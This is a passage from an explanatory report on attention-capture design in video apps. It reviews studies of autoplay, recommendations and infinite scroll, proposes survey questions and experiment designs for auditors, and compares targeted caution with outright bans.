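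People who complained about settings wanted to decide where recommendations appeared, how many there were and what they were about. Some of these complaints were about attention capture, such as one from a person who said that suggestions on nearly every screen led them "down the rabbit hole". Others may not have been, such as one from a person who felt "force-fed" by the list of trending videos. A quarter is therefore a minimum. If every complaint about settings counted, the share would be 57 out of 99, or 58 per cent.

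The other 21 mentions of relevant recommendations were favourable, and one person praised "very good algorithms that know what I like". With only 45 mentions, sampling error alone means the true share of complaints could be anywhere between about 39 and 67 per cent. So the survey doesn't show whether relevant recommendations weaken people's control more often than they support it.

Three people used the "Not interested" option on videos that did interest them, and praised it for removing the temptation. Deleting videos from the watch history would also have changed YouTube's suggestions, but only one person mentioned it.

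YouTube has rebuilt much of its recommender since 2021, so the balance between the three complaints has probably shifted. An auditor can still use the categories, but should collect new numbers.

### Thirteen people redesign the app

For the second half of the study, Lukoff and colleagues met 13 YouTube users in Seattle, aged 18 to 36, one at a time. Each participant first showed how they normally used the app, then drew on paper versions of the home, search and video screens, once to give themselves more control and once to give themselves less.

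In drawings meant to take control away, people hid the search bar and filled the screen with recommendations that scrolled forever, in one case in every direction. One participant compared this to the supermarket chain Costco, where there are no signs and shoppers looking for cookies have to walk down every aisle. Having more choices evidently doesn't always give people more control. They felt more in charge when they started the choice themselves, for example by searching or by picking one of six topics.

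Participants then ranked three versions of several features that the researchers had redesigned, without knowing which version was supposed to give the most control.

| Feature | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-screen recommendations | Unlimited | Three, with a button to show more | None |
| Autoplay | Plays the next recommendation | Shows the next recommendation | Shows no next recommendation |
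| Search | Puts "fun" results first | Lets the user switch between "fun" and "relevant" | Puts relevant results first |
| Saving a video for later | No button | Small button | Large button |

The real app was closest to the low-control version for recommendations and autoplay, and to the medium version for search and saving.

Many participants couldn't name a single favourite, because they wanted control when they had a specific aim but not when they were unwinding. Some cases fell in between, such as a participant who wanted to browse programming videos but not to follow just any suggestion.

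Lukoff and colleagues connected this finding to Alan Rubin's 1984 distinction between instrumental and ritualized television viewing. Instrumental viewing has a goal, usually to learn something, while ritualized viewing is open-ended and helps people relax or pass the time. They concluded that YouTube served ritualized use well and instrumental use badly, because autoplay and endless recommendations interrupted people who had come for something specific. Someone who opens the app for a recipe and is still watching two hours later has moved from instrumental to ritualized use, perhaps without deciding to.

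The participants were 13 fairly young people in one city, reacting to drawings. The researchers also warn that people tend to favour an immediate reward at the moment of choosing, so someone who ranks the version without recommendations first may not choose it late at night.

### Relaxing and drifting

Even if people without a goal want the app to lead, they often aren't content afterwards, according to *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers followed 17 Android users for a week. On a sample of occasions when a participant opened an app, the researchers' software asked "why are you here" and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants reviewed the recorded visits and rated how far they agreed that they regretted each one.

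People regretted visits with "no specific goal" more than visits for any other reason. But they regretted visits for entertainment about as much as visits for information, so leisure itself doesn't seem to be the problem. One participant felt fine about going on Facebook as "a nice break" but worse about using it to put off something else.

Ritualized use includes both of those visits. In the design sessions, people were probably imagining an evening off that they had chosen, which may be why they were happy to give up control. Someone who opens the app by reflex hasn't made that choice. An auditor who finds that most visits to an app are ritualized therefore can't assume that viewers agreed to give up control.

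Guo and colleagues also found that losing track of a goal can matter less than expected. When people opened social media to message someone, their average regret on a seven-point scale was 2.87 if they only exchanged messages and 3.02 if they drifted into something else. It was 3.95 when they had set out to browse. The researchers suggest that people who have done what they came for may be satisfied even if they stay to browse. This finding may not apply to someone who looks up a recipe and then watches two hours of videos, but it suggests that an auditor needs more than evidence of a lost goal.

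### Which features people regret

A rating for a whole app hides large differences between its parts. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) recorded which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk, surveyed the users for a week and interviewed them afterwards. Participants judged a visit partly by what they could have gained by putting the phone down, as the definition of regret in the 2023 criteria predicts.

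Cho and colleagues describe three ways in which features lead to regret:

- Feeds from accounts a person follows encourage habitual checking, and the new posts soon run out.
- Recommendations placed next to a useful feature, such as Instagram's suggested posts beside its search, draw people away from what they came to do.
- Recommendations of very short items keep people watching "just a bit more".

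The finding about followed accounts can be reconciled with the YouTube survey, in which all 35 mentions of subscriptions were favourable. Following a channel lets viewers decide in advance what to watch, which feels like control, but it also gives them a reason to keep checking for something new. An auditor who asks only about control will miss this repeated checking.

Guo and colleagues used a language model to classify 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. People most regretted looking at recommended posts and comments, and least regretted messaging and searching. After accounting for the person's intention, the activity and the length of the visit, the researchers found no significant difference in regret between apps, though the result was close to the usual threshold. The finding about comments matters because none of the eleven types in the 2023 typology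 covers them.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people, mostly students, about 1,445 visits to social media soon after each one ended. YouTube and TikTok had the highest average regret, at 3.80 and 3.61 out of 7, compared with 1.70 for LinkedIn. Even YouTube's average was below the midpoint of 4, so people did not strongly regret the typical visit.

The best predictor of regret was the gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed. Its correlation with regret was 0.48, against 0.20 for the length of the visit, so the gap accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in regret and length for 4 per cent. When the researchers put both into one model, the effect of length halved and the effect of the gap hardly changed.

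This is good evidence for defining attentional harm by intention instead of screen time, but it is weaker than it looks because people reported the gap and the regret in the same questionnaire, after the visit. Someone who is annoyed with herself may decide in hindsight that she had only meant to stay a minute.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that only about 20 per cent of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, while the rest came from differences between visits by the same person. A company would therefore have trouble blaming regret on a few users with poor self-control. People also regretted night-time visits more, even after the researchers accounted for those visits being longer.

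### Does it help to recognise the design?

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 people in the UK ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine of the screens contained a dark pattern. One of those nine was an autoplay notice counting down to the next episode of a series, and 49 per cent of people correctly described what in it might influence them.

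After reading an explanation of each design, people rated how likely it was to influence them and how acceptable it was, on scales from −2 to 2. Autoplay scored 0.72 for influence, the highest of the nine designs, and 0.74 for acceptability, the only average above zero on that scale. The explanations mentioned possible benefits such as ease of use, which may have raised its acceptability score. Still, many people evidently think that autoplay affects what they do and don't object to it, so evidence that a feature is influential doesn't show that its users feel wronged.

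The study's title comes from a participant who felt manipulated by video streaming despite knowing how it worked. People who spotted more of the patterns rated themselves as slightly less likely to be influenced, but a general awareness of manipulative design made little difference. These ratings measure only how easily people thought a design would influence them, because the survey didn't test whether they could resist features like autoplay.

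Respondents also worried more about others than about themselves. On the same scale, worry averaged −0.29 when the question was about the respondent and 0.60 when it was about people in general. A survey that asks whether autoplay is bad for "people" will therefore find more worry than one that asks viewers whether it is bad for them personally.

### Short videos and teenagers

Most of these studies recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about the teenagers at the centre of many lawsuits. In *Do They Stop?*, Natarajan (2024) studied whether teenagers add their own "frictions" to infinite scroll, such as screen locks and reminders. According to Rutgers University's *Teens Are Fighting Social Media Overuse, Rutgers-New Brunswick Research Finds*, the study was based on interviews with 20 teenagers in the United States and Canada. Rutgers presents teenagers as leading the effort against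 overuse while policymakers lag behind. Setting a lock is better evidence of unwanted use than ticking a box in a survey, because the teenager has made an effort to stop. But 20 interviews can't show how many teenagers do this.

Teenagers' trust in a platform's own controls is harder to interpret. Some of the 11 teenagers Dong and colleagues observed thought extra steps in a settings menu were a sign that the platform was being careful. A teenager who says she trusts a screen-time limit may therefore be judging how official it looked when she set it up.

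Users of short-video feeds also can't easily tell whether their attempts to change the feed have worked. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) ran design workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants could not clearly connect what they did in an app with the changes they saw in their feeds or with how they felt afterwards. When they designed their own platforms, they added ways to limit what they consumed and to tell the system directly what they wanted.

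In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls on accounts they ran themselves. Marking a video as "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to stop unwanted content, but TikTok had buried the option in the interface. So people can feel powerless even when a control works, because they never find it or don't notice its effect.

Users can also feel in control when they are not. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people felt more in control of a feed when they had settings to adjust, even if the settings worked at random. A later study found a smaller effect on satisfaction. A platform could therefore improve its score on a survey of perceived control by adding a slider that does nothing. To find out whether a control works, an auditor has to test it on an account, as Kaplan and colleagues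 did.

### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

In the YouTube survey, 28 of the answers that the researchers set aside credited willpower for being in control, with remarks such as "I make my own decisions". Only one blamed willpower for losing control. Lukoff and colleagues read this as a possible self-serving bias, in which people take credit for their successes and blame the app for their failures.

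If that is right, complaints about autoplay and recommendations exaggerate the app's responsibility. But the bias may sometimes run the other way. In their 2023 paper, Lukoff and colleagues cite research in which users often blame their own lack of self-control. These users may never mention autoplay, even if it kept them watching. Self-reports can't show how much of an evening's viewing was due to the feature and how much to the viewer, and a company and its critics can each find answers that support their position.

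Paid online samples add another difficulty. Mechanical Turk workers are used to answering questions on screens, and the 2021 survey admitted only those with a good record of completing tasks. The three-hour minimum also excluded light users. Men made up 63 per cent of the sample, and only about 1 per cent were 55 or older. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' sample matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, but they warn that people who take surveys online probably know more about web design than average. These samples are good enough for discovering what kinds of complaint exist, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of all viewers share them.

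### How to word the survey

An auditor should invite people to a study of how they use a video app, without mentioning addiction or manipulation. The questions should be about particular visits, since regret varies so much from one visit to the next. The form below combines wording from earlier studies with new questions that address their weaknesses.

| When to ask | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
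| On opening the app | "Why are you here?", with "no specific goal" among the answers (Guo and colleagues) | Records the intention before the visit can change how the viewer remembers it |
| On opening the app | How long do you mean to stay, if you have a time in mind? | Allows a comparison with the actual time |
| On leaving | Compared with what you intended, did you spend less time, more time or about the same? (adapted from Ahmed and colleagues) | Shows whether the viewer feels that she overstayed |
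| On leaving | Were the suggestions mostly uninteresting, welcome, or so interesting that you stayed longer than you wanted? | Separates the complaints that the 77 per cent figure combines |
| The next day | Would you rather have spent that time on something else? If so, on what? | Measures regret against a real alternative |
| At the end of the study | What, if anything, made it easier or harder to stop? | Lets people name a feature, themselves or nothing |

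Asking people about their plans as they open the app may make them more careful, so it is better to ask on only some visits. Guo and colleagues left at least ten minutes between the phone sessions they sampled. They waited until the evening to ask about regret because people need time to compare what they did with what they might have done. For late-night viewing, it is better to ask the next morning, because the viewer then knows how tired she is.

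The timing of a survey also affects who answers it. The software in *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) displayed a questionnaire when people stopped scrolling, and the paper cites earlier evidence that this gets more responses than asking at regular intervals. But the questionnaire appeared only after someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break and dismissed a prompt. The median visit that Ahmed and colleagues recorded lasted 1.4 minutes, so a survey timed like this would miss most visits and make long visits seem typical.

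The auditor should also record what people do, with their permission. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) pairs a survey of TikTok users with records of their activity. *Can't Stop* (2026) also used both kinds of evidence, for 104 people scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. When they stopped scrolling, participants reported on their situation, including how sleepy they were. The record should show whether autoplay was on and whether the viewer tapped on each video or let it start by itself, because viewers may otherwise blame autoplay for a night when they had switched it off.

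## Testing what happens when the feature is changed

Viewers may not know what autoplay does to them, but researchers can find out by turning it off for some people and leaving it on for others. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups should have similar habits, tastes and free time. Any large difference in how the groups then behave is probably due to autoplay.

Without the second group, it is hard to tell what caused a change. Suppose the cook turns off autoplay at the start of January and watches 20 minutes less a day than she did in December. Autoplay may have been keeping her watching, or her holiday may have ended. She may also have changed the setting because she had already decided to watch less.

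Even a well-run experiment can't show harm if it measures only viewing time, since viewers may have wanted the extra minutes.

### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned half to turn it off for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. The other half kept it on, so the next episode began after five seconds unless they intervened. A browser extension checked that nobody changed the setting. Afterwards, participants asked Netflix for their viewing records and passed them to the researchers, who compared the study period with the previous six months.

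| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between videos within a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

The 21 minutes is the difference between two increases in viewing. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix more often, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. For example, if the group with autoplay had gone from 50 minutes a day to 80 and the other from 50 to 59, the effect would be 30 − 9 = 21 minutes. It would therefore be wrong to divide 21 by 50 and conclude that turning off autoplay cuts viewing by 42 per cent. Without a control group, the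 researchers might have concluded that turning it off makes people watch more.

Sessions became shorter in the group without autoplay and stayed about the same length in the group with it.

To judge whether these differences were unusually large, the researchers compared them with 164 earlier 11-day periods. But each period started only a day after the previous one, so they overlapped heavily. Six months contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods, so the comparison gives a rougher idea of normal variation than 164 separate periods would.

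Netflix's records also don't show whether anyone was watching what it played. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, so the 21 minutes may include time when episodes kept playing after they had dozed off.

Before the study, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62 per cent disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically, even though all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned it off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant noticed that reaching for the remote made it easier to keep count of episodes.

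Half of the participants wanted autoplay back, and Netflix could fairly cite them in support of the feature. But they answered before they knew the results, so they were judging a convenience they had noticed without necessarily having noticed the drawback. Some just wanted to put things back as they were.

### What a fall of 21 minutes means

Suppose turning off autoplay reduces playback by 21 minutes a day for two groups of viewers. The first group often stays longer than they want to, while the second mostly enjoys the extra episodes. Both groups then spend some of the time they gained on short videos in another app.

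| Minutes per day | Viewers who often overstay | Viewers who enjoy the extra episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Netflix playback | 21 | 21 |
| Of which: nobody was watching | 6 | 6 |
| Of which: watched and regretted | 9 | 3 |
| Of which: watched and welcome | 6 | 12 |
| New regretted time in another app | 4 | 4 |
| Net fall in regretted time | 5 | −1 |

Netflix would record the same fall in viewing time for both groups. But the first group gets back five minutes a day that it would have regretted and loses six that it would have enjoyed. The second loses 12 minutes of welcome viewing and regrets slightly more of its time than before.

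These divisions are invented, and Schaffner and colleagues did not measure them. Their average could also hide large differences between people. If one viewer in five watched 105 minutes less a day and the rest didn't change, the average reduction would still be 21 minutes.

The experiment provides good evidence that autoplay prolongs sessions. The longer gaps between episodes when it was off suggest that a pause raises the probability of stopping, as described in the earlier example. But before calling Netflix's autoplay an attention-capture dark pattern, an auditor would also need to know whether viewers had meant to watch the extra episodes, whether they regretted watching them, and what they did instead when autoplay was off.

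### Starting by default and watching because of the default

Ofcom's *Does autoplay distort what we watch online?* (2023) describes a much larger randomised trial by the UK communications regulator. Ofcom showed 2,800 adults six clips on an imitation video platform, with a warning before each potentially harmful one. Some people had to click to watch or skip those clips. For others, the clip either played or was skipped automatically after five seconds unless they made a choice.

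Just under a quarter of people skipped the clip when they had to choose, compared with 16 per cent with autoplay and 48 per cent with automatic skipping. Both defaults had an effect, but autoplay reduced skipping by only about 8 percentage points, while automatic skipping increased it by about 24. Ofcom suggests that people noticed the contradiction between a warning and a countdown to the clip, and so chose more actively.

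Of the 84 per cent who watched with autoplay, about half clicked to start the clip and half let the countdown run out. So roughly 42 per cent of the whole group watched by default, but most of them would presumably have watched anyway, since about three-quarters of people watched when they had to click. An auditor who attributed every clip that started by itself to autoplay would overstate autoplay's effect about fivefold.

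The participants knew they were in a study, and people may respond differently to a warning about a harmful clip than to the next episode of a comedy. The trial also measured whether people watched particular clips, not how long they stayed.

### Children who had already decided when to stop

An experiment can come closer to measuring attentional harm if people say beforehand when they want to stop. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues did this with preschool children, who used an app called Coco's Videos to make a playlist of YouTube videos to watch. *Apps for children should emphasize parent and child choice, researchers say* (University of Washington Information School, 2018) describes three versions of the app. One locked children out of further videos, one suggested another activity and one kept playing new videos.

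When the playlist ended as planned, children regularly put the tablet away themselves and told their parents what they were going to do next, even though they knew they could ask for more videos. When new videos started automatically, children watched more, were less likely to turn the tablet off themselves, and were more likely to need a parent to intervene. Hiniker reports these results in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation* (2018).

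This is better evidence of a lost goal than the Netflix result, because the child had chosen the playlist and autoplay continued past its end. A parent also had to step in, a burden that viewing records would miss. However, Hiniker's account gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and adults may find it easier than four-year-olds to stop.

### More minutes and better ratings

In the SwitchTube trial, Lukoff and colleagues found that people could spend more time in an app and still feel better about it. They built an Android app for watching YouTube videos and gave it to 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each participant used three versions for a week each:

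- *Explore* had endless recommendations, related videos and autoplay. It also secretly added the word "viral" to every search to make the results more distracting.
- *Focus* opened with a search bar, hid the home-page recommendations unless the user chose to see them, and had no related videos or autoplay.
- *Switch* let people move between the other two.

| Median | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
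| Minutes per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started per week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Sense of agency, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals, out of 7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated Focus above Explore on all three scales, even though they spent more time in Focus. They started fewer videos there but stayed with each one longer, and one participant said the time in Focus felt better spent. Someone who measured only minutes would have concluded that removing autoplay and recommendations had made things worse.

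The trial can't show which change helped, because Focus removed several features at once. One participant did say that autoplay "was a big reason for continual watching". But Explore may also have scored badly because its search was poor. Another participant couldn't find the Spanish-language music videos he wanted. Explore's recommendations weren't personalised either, so they were probably less tempting than YouTube's own.

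Participants could also still use YouTube itself, and the researchers did not measure whether they used it less. Before the trial, they typically spent 87 minutes a day in YouTube's phone app, compared with about 21 in Focus. The extra time in Focus may therefore have replaced time on YouTube.

Switch had the highest ratings. Its lead over Explore was statistically significant on all three scales, but its lead over Focus was significant only for satisfaction. Everyone used Switch last, so people may have liked it partly because they had learned how the app worked. They changed modes a median of 8.5 times that week. Some used search in Focus to find what they had come for, then turned on Explore to see related videos. That would suit the cook, who could find her recipe before seeing any suggestions.

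### Absorption while scrolling

Researchers can also measure whether a design makes people lose awareness of what they are doing. *I Don’t Even Remember What I Read* (Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested Chirp, the Twitter interface mentioned earlier, on 43 users for four weeks, with a different version each week. One version was plain, one changed the feed, one added tools for monitoring use and one did both. The researchers varied the order between participants, so practice is less likely to explain the results.

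The changes to the feed let people sort accounts into short lists and added a label where previously seen posts began. The monitoring tools were a page of usage statistics and a prompt every 20 minutes to choose whether to continue. After three minutes in the app, and every 15 minutes after that, people rated how much they agreed that they were using Chirp "without really paying attention".

Participants reported feeling less absorbed when reading lists than when reading the main feed, and less absorbed when they reached the label than when they scrolled into old posts without one. Both results fit the idea that an end point helps people notice what they are doing.

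But people chose when to read a list, and those who were already paying attention may have been more likely to open one. Baughan and colleagues also averaged the ratings over each day, so they couldn't tell whether a person saw the label before or after giving a rating. The links between design and absorption are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups in the Netflix study.

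The message that appeared every 20 minutes had little immediate effect. Thirteen people used it to leave the app a total of 28 times. On 22 of those occasions they had already dismissed it at least once, and one person had dismissed it nine times.

Absorption was also fairly uncommon. Only 18 of the 43 participants ever agreed that they weren't paying attention, though asking after just three minutes may have missed longer periods. Some described getting lost in social media as a relaxing break, so an auditor who uses this measure should also ask people whether they minded.

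### Recommendations, infinite scroll and short videos

A platform can detect effects far too small for a university study to pick up. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) measured how roughly two months of improvements to Netflix's recommender affected viewing. The improvements raised the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent, which is less than half a day more per year for someone who watches on 200 days. The effect held steady or grew during the experiment, so it wasn't just a response to novelty.

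Such small gains can add up. The same paper cites an estimate that going back to the main type of algorithm from ten years ago would reduce viewing days by 4 per cent. But a better recommender may bring people back because it helps them find programmes they are glad to have seen, and we can't distinguish this from attention capture by counting viewing days.

Researchers have less experimental evidence about infinite scroll than about autoplay. Schaffner and colleagues wrote that others still needed to quantify the effects of infinite scroll. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) tests small obstacles that interrupt scrolling, and cites an earlier finding by Monge Roffarello and De Russis that people felt more in control when an app nudged them for scrolling too fast. An interrupted feed is still endless, so giving the feed an end might work even if interruptions fail.

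The same problem affects research on short videos. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), 84 people watched YouTube Shorts in a laboratory with cushions and blankets. An app showed them different reminders of themselves, and the researchers report that seeing their own face live interrupted mindless scrolling. Participants could watch for no more than 30 minutes, so the experiment could not reproduce the hours-long sessions that people complain about most. It also compared ways of interrupting the feed and did not test what happens without a feed.

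### What TikTok's own tests found

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reached it had to enter a passcode and make an "active decision" to continue (Fortune, 2023). When TikTok tested the tool, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4 per cent. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported this result from documents that became public through a faulty redaction in a Kentucky lawsuit.

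In its documents, TikTok described success as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and one project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". TikTok told Allyn and colleagues that the complaint used selective, misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context.

The result is good evidence that this prompt did little to reduce average use. TikTok's feed was the same before and after the passcode, so the result doesn't show that the feed has little effect on how long people stay. Some teenagers could also have benefited more than the average suggests. If one in ten had cut their use by 15 minutes and the rest had ignored the prompt, the average fall would still have been 1.5 minutes.

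The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) reports research there suggesting that encouragement from platforms to spend less time online can lead some users to spend hours longer. An auditor should therefore check how many people increased their use as well as the average change.

Lukoff and colleagues offer a possible reason why prompts have so little effect. They cite research suggesting that people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations and are not especially good at resisting them. A teenager who sees a passcode screen after an hour has to resist a temptation that a home page without recommendations would have let her avoid.

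TikTok also tested a safer feed meant to stop people from seeing too much of the same kind of distressing content. The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg's account of a sealed document, reports that the company withheld it from a control group for up to a year to see whether it reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement. Senator Blackburn's office wrote in a letter that the group contained about 10 per cent of TikTok's US users, reportedly 15 million people, including minors. The group included a 16-year-old boy who was shown a stream of content about suicide and self-harm and later died by suicide. His case alone can't establish what the safer feed would have changed.

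This test concerned distressing content, not lost time, but it suggests that a large platform could run a very precise experiment on attentional harm if it chose to measure regret as well as engagement.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test changes one feature and keeps everything else the same. In *WatchLens* (2026), researchers gave 30 students a video app in which only the suggestions on the watch page varied. The suggestions were diverse for two days and similar to the current video for another two, with half the students starting on each type. This design isolates the effect of the suggestions well, but two days with each type is too short to learn much about habits. The students also had to watch for at least 20 minutes a day, which would hide any effect on people who would otherwise have watched less.

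A month with each setting would be a reasonable minimum for a video platform, because people need time to get used to a change and some stop cooperating. In one study that Lukoff and colleagues cite, users of a tool for limiting distractions started with strict measures and gradually moved to easier ones.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

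*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's viewing varies, and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If *s* is 60 minutes a day, detecting a fall of 21 minutes takes about 131 people per group, and detecting TikTok's 1.5 minutes takes 25,600.

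Using records of earlier viewing reduces these numbers. If people's viewing before the study correlates at 0.8 with their viewing during it, the first figure falls to about 47. Without such records, a study with 40 people per group could reliably detect only effects of about 38 minutes or more. If it found no effect, a company could not cite that result as proof that autoplay has none.

The researchers should record viewing time automatically, since people's own estimates match recorded time only moderately well. Monge Roffarello and colleagues write that attention-capture designs aim to increase continuous use, daily visits and interactions such as clicks, so it makes sense to measure all three. With participants' permission, the records should also cover other apps and devices. A viewer who loses autoplay on her phone could easily move to a television, although Lukoff and colleagues cite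 a study in which limiting one service did not increase time spent on others.

The researchers also need to ask people, on a sample of visits, whether they did what they came for, how much control they felt and, the next day, whether they regretted the time they spent. They could use the survey questions suggested earlier. They should keep the answers separate for different kinds of visit, because removing autoplay may help someone watching late at night but annoy someone playing music at work, and the two effects could cancel out in an average.

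| Viewing time without the feature | Goals, control and regret | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Improve | The feature kept people longer than they wanted |
| Falls | No clear change | The feature prolongs viewing, but viewers may not mind |
| Falls | Get worse | People lost something they wanted |
| Stays the same or rises | Improve | The feature affected what people watched, or how, more than how long |
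| No clear change | No clear change | No evidence of harm, if the study was large enough |

SwitchTube's Focus version fits the fourth row. The Netflix experiment could fit any of the first three, because Schaffner and colleagues did not ask about regret after each session.

Whoever runs the test should also set a rule for stopping it early if people come to harm, and publish beforehand which results would count against the feature. Lukoff and colleagues registered their predictions before looking at the data. They predicted that Explore's recommendations would make people more satisfied in the short term than Focus would, but reported the opposite.

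## Choosing a response: careful use or prohibition

If an auditor's test shows that autoplay keeps late-night viewers watching longer than they want to, but that people who play music at work would miss it, she still has to decide what to recommend. Lukoff and colleagues argued in 2021 that designers need a common language of attention-capture dark patterns, and that its message should be "be careful when X" rather than "never X". They thought banning features such as autoplay and recommendations would probably reduce people's sense of agency in many situations where they just want to explore.

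Monge Roffarello and colleagues endorsed this position in their 2023 typology and wrote that it would be problematic to ban their eleven patterns in every situation. Lukoff co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* uses moral philosophy to reach a similar conclusion, that dark patterns are ethically problematic but not always wrong. It recommends judging each case by its consequences, the duties involved and the virtues at stake.

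### The argument for "be careful when"

The argument has three steps:

1. The same feature helps people on some visits and harms them on others.
2. A ban removes the help along with the harm.
3. A named pattern, with examples and counterexamples, lets people tell the two kinds of visit apart.

If all three are true, designers can learn when to avoid a feature and don't have to give it up altogether.

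The first step is well supported, because people want more control when they have a specific goal and less when they are unwinding. But "some visits" could mean half of them or one in fifty. People can also like a feature without needing it. Someone who plays music at work could make a playlist instead, so autoplay benefits her only to the extent that it works better than a playlist.

The second step is true of most bans, but it doesn't show that a ban would be a mistake. That depends on how much help and harm there is, and on how well a more careful measure would work. Let *H* be the total harm a feature does and *B* its total benefit compared with the next best option. A ban that works perfectly gains *H* − *B*. A targeted measure that prevents a share *d* of the harm and loses a share *f* of the benefit gains *dH* − *fB*. The targeted measure is better than the ban when

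(1 − *f*)*B* > (1 − *d*)*H*

Careful use is better than prohibition only if the benefit it keeps is greater than the harm it fails to prevent. Suppose a late-night pause in autoplay prevents half the harm and loses a tenth of the benefit. All amounts in the table are in minutes, or their equivalent in convenience, for a group of viewers.

| | No good substitute for autoplay | Playlists are a good substitute |
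|---|---|---|
| Harm from autoplay | 600 | 600 |
| Benefit of autoplay | 750 | 100 |
| Net gain from a ban | −150 | 500 |
| Net gain from a late-night pause | 225 | 290 |

These numbers are invented. A ban removes something useful in both columns, but it is still the better choice in the second. Real bans also don't work perfectly. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) describes dark patterns as "shape-shifting", which makes them hard to ban completely. For example, if a law prohibited autoplay between videos, a company could join ten clips into one long video.

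The third step is the weakest, because people find it hard to apply the names. In *Defending Against the Dark Arts*, Mildner, Freye and colleagues (2023) gave six researchers in human-computer interaction definitions of 69 dark patterns and two hours of preparation. The six then looked for the patterns on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. They recorded 548 instances but only 31 of the 69 types. Some of the others, such as the game patterns, probably weren't there to find. The overlap between names is more worrying. The researchers recorded "Interface Interference" 58 times and "Visual Interference" 51 times, and 50 cases received both names.

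The same study gave 193 ordinary users a general definition and 16 screenshots, half of which contained dark patterns. Users answered "yes" to 28 per cent of the screenshots with dark patterns and to 9 per cent of those without, so they could see a difference but missed or were unsure about most of the patterns. Attention capture would probably be harder to spot. The researchers chose patterns that were visible in a still image, whereas a screenshot of autoplay's countdown looks the same whether the viewer is playing music at work or losing sleep.

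Paired examples and counterexamples might help people more than a general definition. To test this, researchers could give half the participants a definition and the other half a guide of the kind Lukoff and colleagues propose, then ask both groups to judge descriptions of visits.

Platforms can tell visits apart more easily, since they know the time, what the viewer searched for and how long she has been watching. Lukoff and colleagues cite studies in which software predicted people's type of use on Pinterest and on smartphones with high confidence. They suggest that YouTube could hide recommendations when it is confident that someone has come for something specific, and open with a search bar when it isn't sure. But a company that makes money from viewing time would then be deciding which visits count as leisure. The advice to "be careful when" helps designers who want to follow it, but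 regulators also need a way to deal with designers who don't.

### Using the vocabulary

Teaching is the least controversial use. Ahuja and Kumar (2024) had 15 design students think aloud during design sessions before and after a two-hour workshop on persuasive design, dark patterns and ethics. They found that such teaching can affect how students generate ideas and narrow them down. In *Understanding "Dark" Design Roles in Computing Education*, Gray, Chivukula and colleagues (2021) watched computing students work on realistic problems and identified several "dark" roles in which students manipulated users or put other stakeholders' needs first. Both were laboratory studies, so they can't show what the students would do in a company that rewards engagement.

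Naming and shaming has a longer record, though mostly against dark patterns that affect people's money or privacy. Monge Roffarello and colleagues credit Brignull's gallery and hashtag campaign with making designers more aware of dark patterns, attracting press coverage and prompting regulatory hearings. They also describe an EU consumer rule that forbids pre-selected extras in shopping baskets and pre-selected newsletter subscriptions, but not pre-selected options in general. The rule is a good example of turning "be careful when" into a firm prohibition. The name "Sneak into Basket" may not have produced it, though, since shoppers had good reason to complain about unwanted purchases anyway.

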